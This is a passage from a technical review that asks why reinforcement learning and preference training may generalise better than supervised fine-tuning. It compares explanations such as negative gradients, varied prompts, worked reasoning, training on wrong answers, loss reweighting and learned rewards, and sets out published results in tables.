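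The advantage did not reliably last when the team continued training with reinforcement learning on four-number problems. The main experiments also used short answers and small models. Even if fresh data helps on its own, the negative gradient may help too, and the two worked well together in Tajwar and colleagues' reward experiments.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

The phrase "SFT memorises, RL generalises" comes from the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), who trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision model on two tasks, each in a text and an image version. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The table shows the success rate in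 the card game and per-step accuracy in navigation, both under the unfamiliar rules.

| Task | Starting score | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Most of the difference comes from SFT's decline. In text navigation, the two methods end 90.5 points apart, and SFT's decline accounts for 79.5 of those points. The starting model could follow the new instructions quite well, and SFT destroyed this ability.

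RL's lead in this comparison also has many possible explanations. RL started from an SFT checkpoint, used PPO and let the model revise its answers over several attempts. After each attempt, the prompt included the model's earlier answers and messages from a program that checked them. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more attempts improved generalisation, a benefit unrelated to the sign of the gradient.

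Lin, Sang and colleagues argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) that SFT failed because its prompts never varied. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen model trained with the same instructions in every example to answer "up", "down", "left" and "right" scored zero when new instructions assigned numbers to the moves. When the team kept the new instructions but accepted only the old words as answers, the model scored 93 per cent, close to its 98 per cent on the training task. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instructions.

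To fix this, they varied the names of the moves and the values of the face cards during training, and replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had been given a little SFT on worked reasoning.

| Training | Sokoban, unfamiliar symbols (Qwen) | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes (Qwen) | Cards worth 11–13 (Qwen) | Five cards (Qwen) | Cards worth 11–13 (Llama) | Five cards (Llama) |
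|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 84 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 22 | 28 | 86 | 26 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 40 | 89 | 29 | 89 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55 | 10 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 37 |

SFT with both changes beat reinforcement learning on every test in the table except Llama's five-card games. Varied prompts solved the problem of unfamiliar symbols but barely helped with the card values that Chu and colleagues had used. Nearly all the improvement on those card values came from worked reasoning, probably because it lets the model convert each card to its new value before starting the arithmetic.

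These results show that SFT can generalise well on such tasks without a negative gradient. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning has no advantage of its own. The team first trained a Qwen3-8B model on each task with reinforcement learning, then used the worked reasoning from only its correct answers as SFT data, so a negative gradient may have helped to create that data.

The reinforcement-learning baseline was also weak in places. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model solved only 43 per cent of Sokoban puzzles like those in training, compared with 99 per cent after SFT with both changes. The team reports no reinforcement-learning run with varied prompts. They also selected each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

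For vision-language models, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap. Preference data could benefit in a similar way, because comparisons often cover several answers to each prompt, while an SFT dataset may contain only one. But Lin, Sang and colleagues tested only tasks with definite solutions and leave open whether their remedy works for open-ended writing.

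### Wrong reasoning as a training target

If rejected outputs help because they contain useful and varied text, a model might benefit from imitating them. *Learning from Mistakes* tests this with ordinary SFT. Qwen3-8B wrote worked answers to mathematics problems and to MMLU's general-knowledge questions. The study labelled each answer right or wrong by its final result, then trained separate models on right answers, wrong answers and an equal mixture. The models it trained were four Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and one Llama model.

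The team also developed GLOW, a method that gives more weight to examples on which the model is improving slowly. If the loss on an example fell by Δ since the previous epoch, its weight is

$$w = \alpha\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta)\big)$$

Here α and β are settings of the method, and this β is unrelated to the β in DPO. With β = 12, an example whose loss did not change has a weight of 0.5α, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 has a weight of about 0.23α. The weight is always positive, so training never directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer. The table shows the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B after training on the mathematics answers.

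| Training targets | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Right answers | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Wrong answers | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |
| Both, with GLOW | 55.2 | 67.3 | 55.9 |

Training on wrong answers worked as well as training on right ones for mathematics, and much better for general reasoning. The paper reports that GLOW improved this model's results outside the training domain by 5.51 per cent over SFT on right answers alone. A simple average over the four groups of unfamiliar benchmarks, two for each training set, gives a gain of about 7.0 points. Mixing right and wrong answers without weighting gives 4.6 of those points, so most of the gain comes from including the wrong answers and the rest from the weighting.

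According to *Learning from Mistakes*, training on wrong answers helps because they contain many sound steps and more varied reasoning, which makes them harder to memorise. The training loss did fall more slowly on wrong answers in the early epochs, and the resulting models spread their probability more widely while reasoning. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to a negative gradient could therefore come from training on more varied data.

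However, many of the "wrong" answers may have been right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to classify the errors in the mathematics data, and it placed 2,599 of 3,660 answers in a category for faulty reference answers and correct answers that the checking program misread. In the MMLU data, this category held only 23 per cent of the answers, and the advantage of training on wrong answers over right ones was also much smaller. With that data, the 7B Qwen model gained an advantage of 3.6 points on mathematics and 0.7 on planning and medicine. The large gains after mathematics training may therefore come from harder or more unusual problems and have little to do with mistakes.

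Some of the scores probably also depend on whether the scoring program can read the format of a model's answer. The untrained Llama model scored 0.47 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10 per cent. Training on wrong answers might have preserved or taught a more readable format than training on right ones did.

For a small step, raising an output's probability moves the parameters in the opposite direction from lowering it, so the same text cannot help in both roles for the same reason. The negative gradient could still help in other settings. Zhu and colleagues lowered the probability of a model's own fresh mistakes, which shifted probability to alternatives the model could already produce. Here, the students imitated a stronger model and could learn new steps from it. Setlur and colleagues' per-step method also avoids much of the conflict, because it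 does not treat the correct opening steps of a wrong solution as errors.

### How the loss weights each output

A different explanation attributes SFT's poor generalisation to the strength of its updates. Lin, Sang and colleagues describe work by Wu and colleagues (2025) that treats the SFT loss as a badly specified form of on-policy reinforcement learning and corrects it by reweighting. The connection follows from rewriting the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own outputs:

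$$\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^+]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the sampled output matches the target and 0 otherwise. SFT therefore resembles REINFORCE with a reward that is zero for every output except the target and grows as the target becomes less probable. If the model would write the target once in 1,000 samples, the reward is 1,000. Such large rewards could force the model to copy accidental details of wording that do not matter on new prompts.

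Multiplying the loss by the target's current probability, treated as a constant, cancels this factor. For a one-token answer with probability p, the gradient that raises the token's logit has size 1 − p under SFT and p(1 − p) under the corrected loss. The correction halves the gradient at p = 0.5 but makes it 100 times smaller at p = 0.01, so the model hardly learns from targets to which it gives low probability.

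This correction has no negative gradient and should protect existing abilities. But it would make SFT even worse at teaching rare outputs, which is where Tajwar and colleagues found the negative gradient most useful. A model that generalises better after reweighting may do so only because training changed it less.

In a related test, Lin, Sang and colleagues added penalties that kept the SFT model close to its starting point. The penalties improved generalisation to unfamiliar instructions compared with SFT on bare answers, but by less than varied prompts did, so the choice of data mattered more on these tasks than the strength of the updates. The penalties could also slightly reduce performance on harder problems.

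SFT and DPO can also be written in the same terms. From the definition of the implicit reward,

$$-\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) = -\frac{\hat r(x,y^+)}{\beta} - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

The last term does not change during training, so SFT amounts to raising the implicit reward of the preferred output. DPO also raises this reward, but adds a negative gradient and a weight that shrinks during training.

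A loss can keep the shrinking weight and drop the negative gradient:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)\big)$$

If DPO generalises better mainly because it stops updating the model on examples the model has already learned, this loss should generalise about as well. The loss is the limiting case of DPO-Shift with f = 0, but that study reports MT-Bench scores only for f = 0.5 and above.

Wang and colleagues came close to this test in an early run that left out the part of the DPO loss that lowers the probability of rejected outputs. The win rate was lower, which suggests that the shrinking weight does not explain all of DPO's advantage, although smaller updates may also have contributed to the lower win rate.

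### How a learned reward could help

Judging an answer can be easier than writing one. For example, checking a Sokoban solution only requires following the moves, but finding one requires a search. If judges apply a fairly simple rule, a reward model may learn that rule from limited data and score new answers correctly. A language model trained on those scores could then learn behaviour that the original examples did not show, with or without a negative gradient.

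Best-of-16 sampling matched or beat RLHF on some of Kirk and colleagues' unfamiliar inputs, which supports this explanation. The iterative DPO experiment by Lin, Seto and colleagues also supports it, since a separate reward model produced a larger gain than DPO's implicit reward under the same loss. But a good reward does not make the negative gradient redundant. In Tajwar and colleagues' Min Length task, adding a negative gradient to on-policy training helped even though the reward stayed the same.

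### Removing only the negative gradient

An experimenter could compare these explanations by setting the weight on rejected outputs to zero and keeping everything else the same, including the prompts, the preferred outputs and their weights, the source of the samples and the reward. The runs should also end at similar distances from the reference model. Fixed preference pairs suit this test better than fresh samples, because with fresh samples the sign of a coefficient depends on the baseline. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the generalisation gap if it alone is correct.

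| Source of better generalisation | Gap after removing only the negative gradient | Change that should widen the gap instead |
|---|---|---|
| Negative gradient | Wider | None of the changes below |
| On-policy data | About the same | Training on old outputs or another model's outputs |
| Varied prompts and worked reasoning | About the same | Using one prompt template or bare answers |
| Variety in the target outputs | About the same | Keeping only similar, easily learned targets |
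| Smaller changes to the model | About the same | Raising the learning rate |
| A weight that shrinks during training | About the same | Keeping the preferred output at full weight |
| A learned reward | About the same | Using a less accurate reward model |
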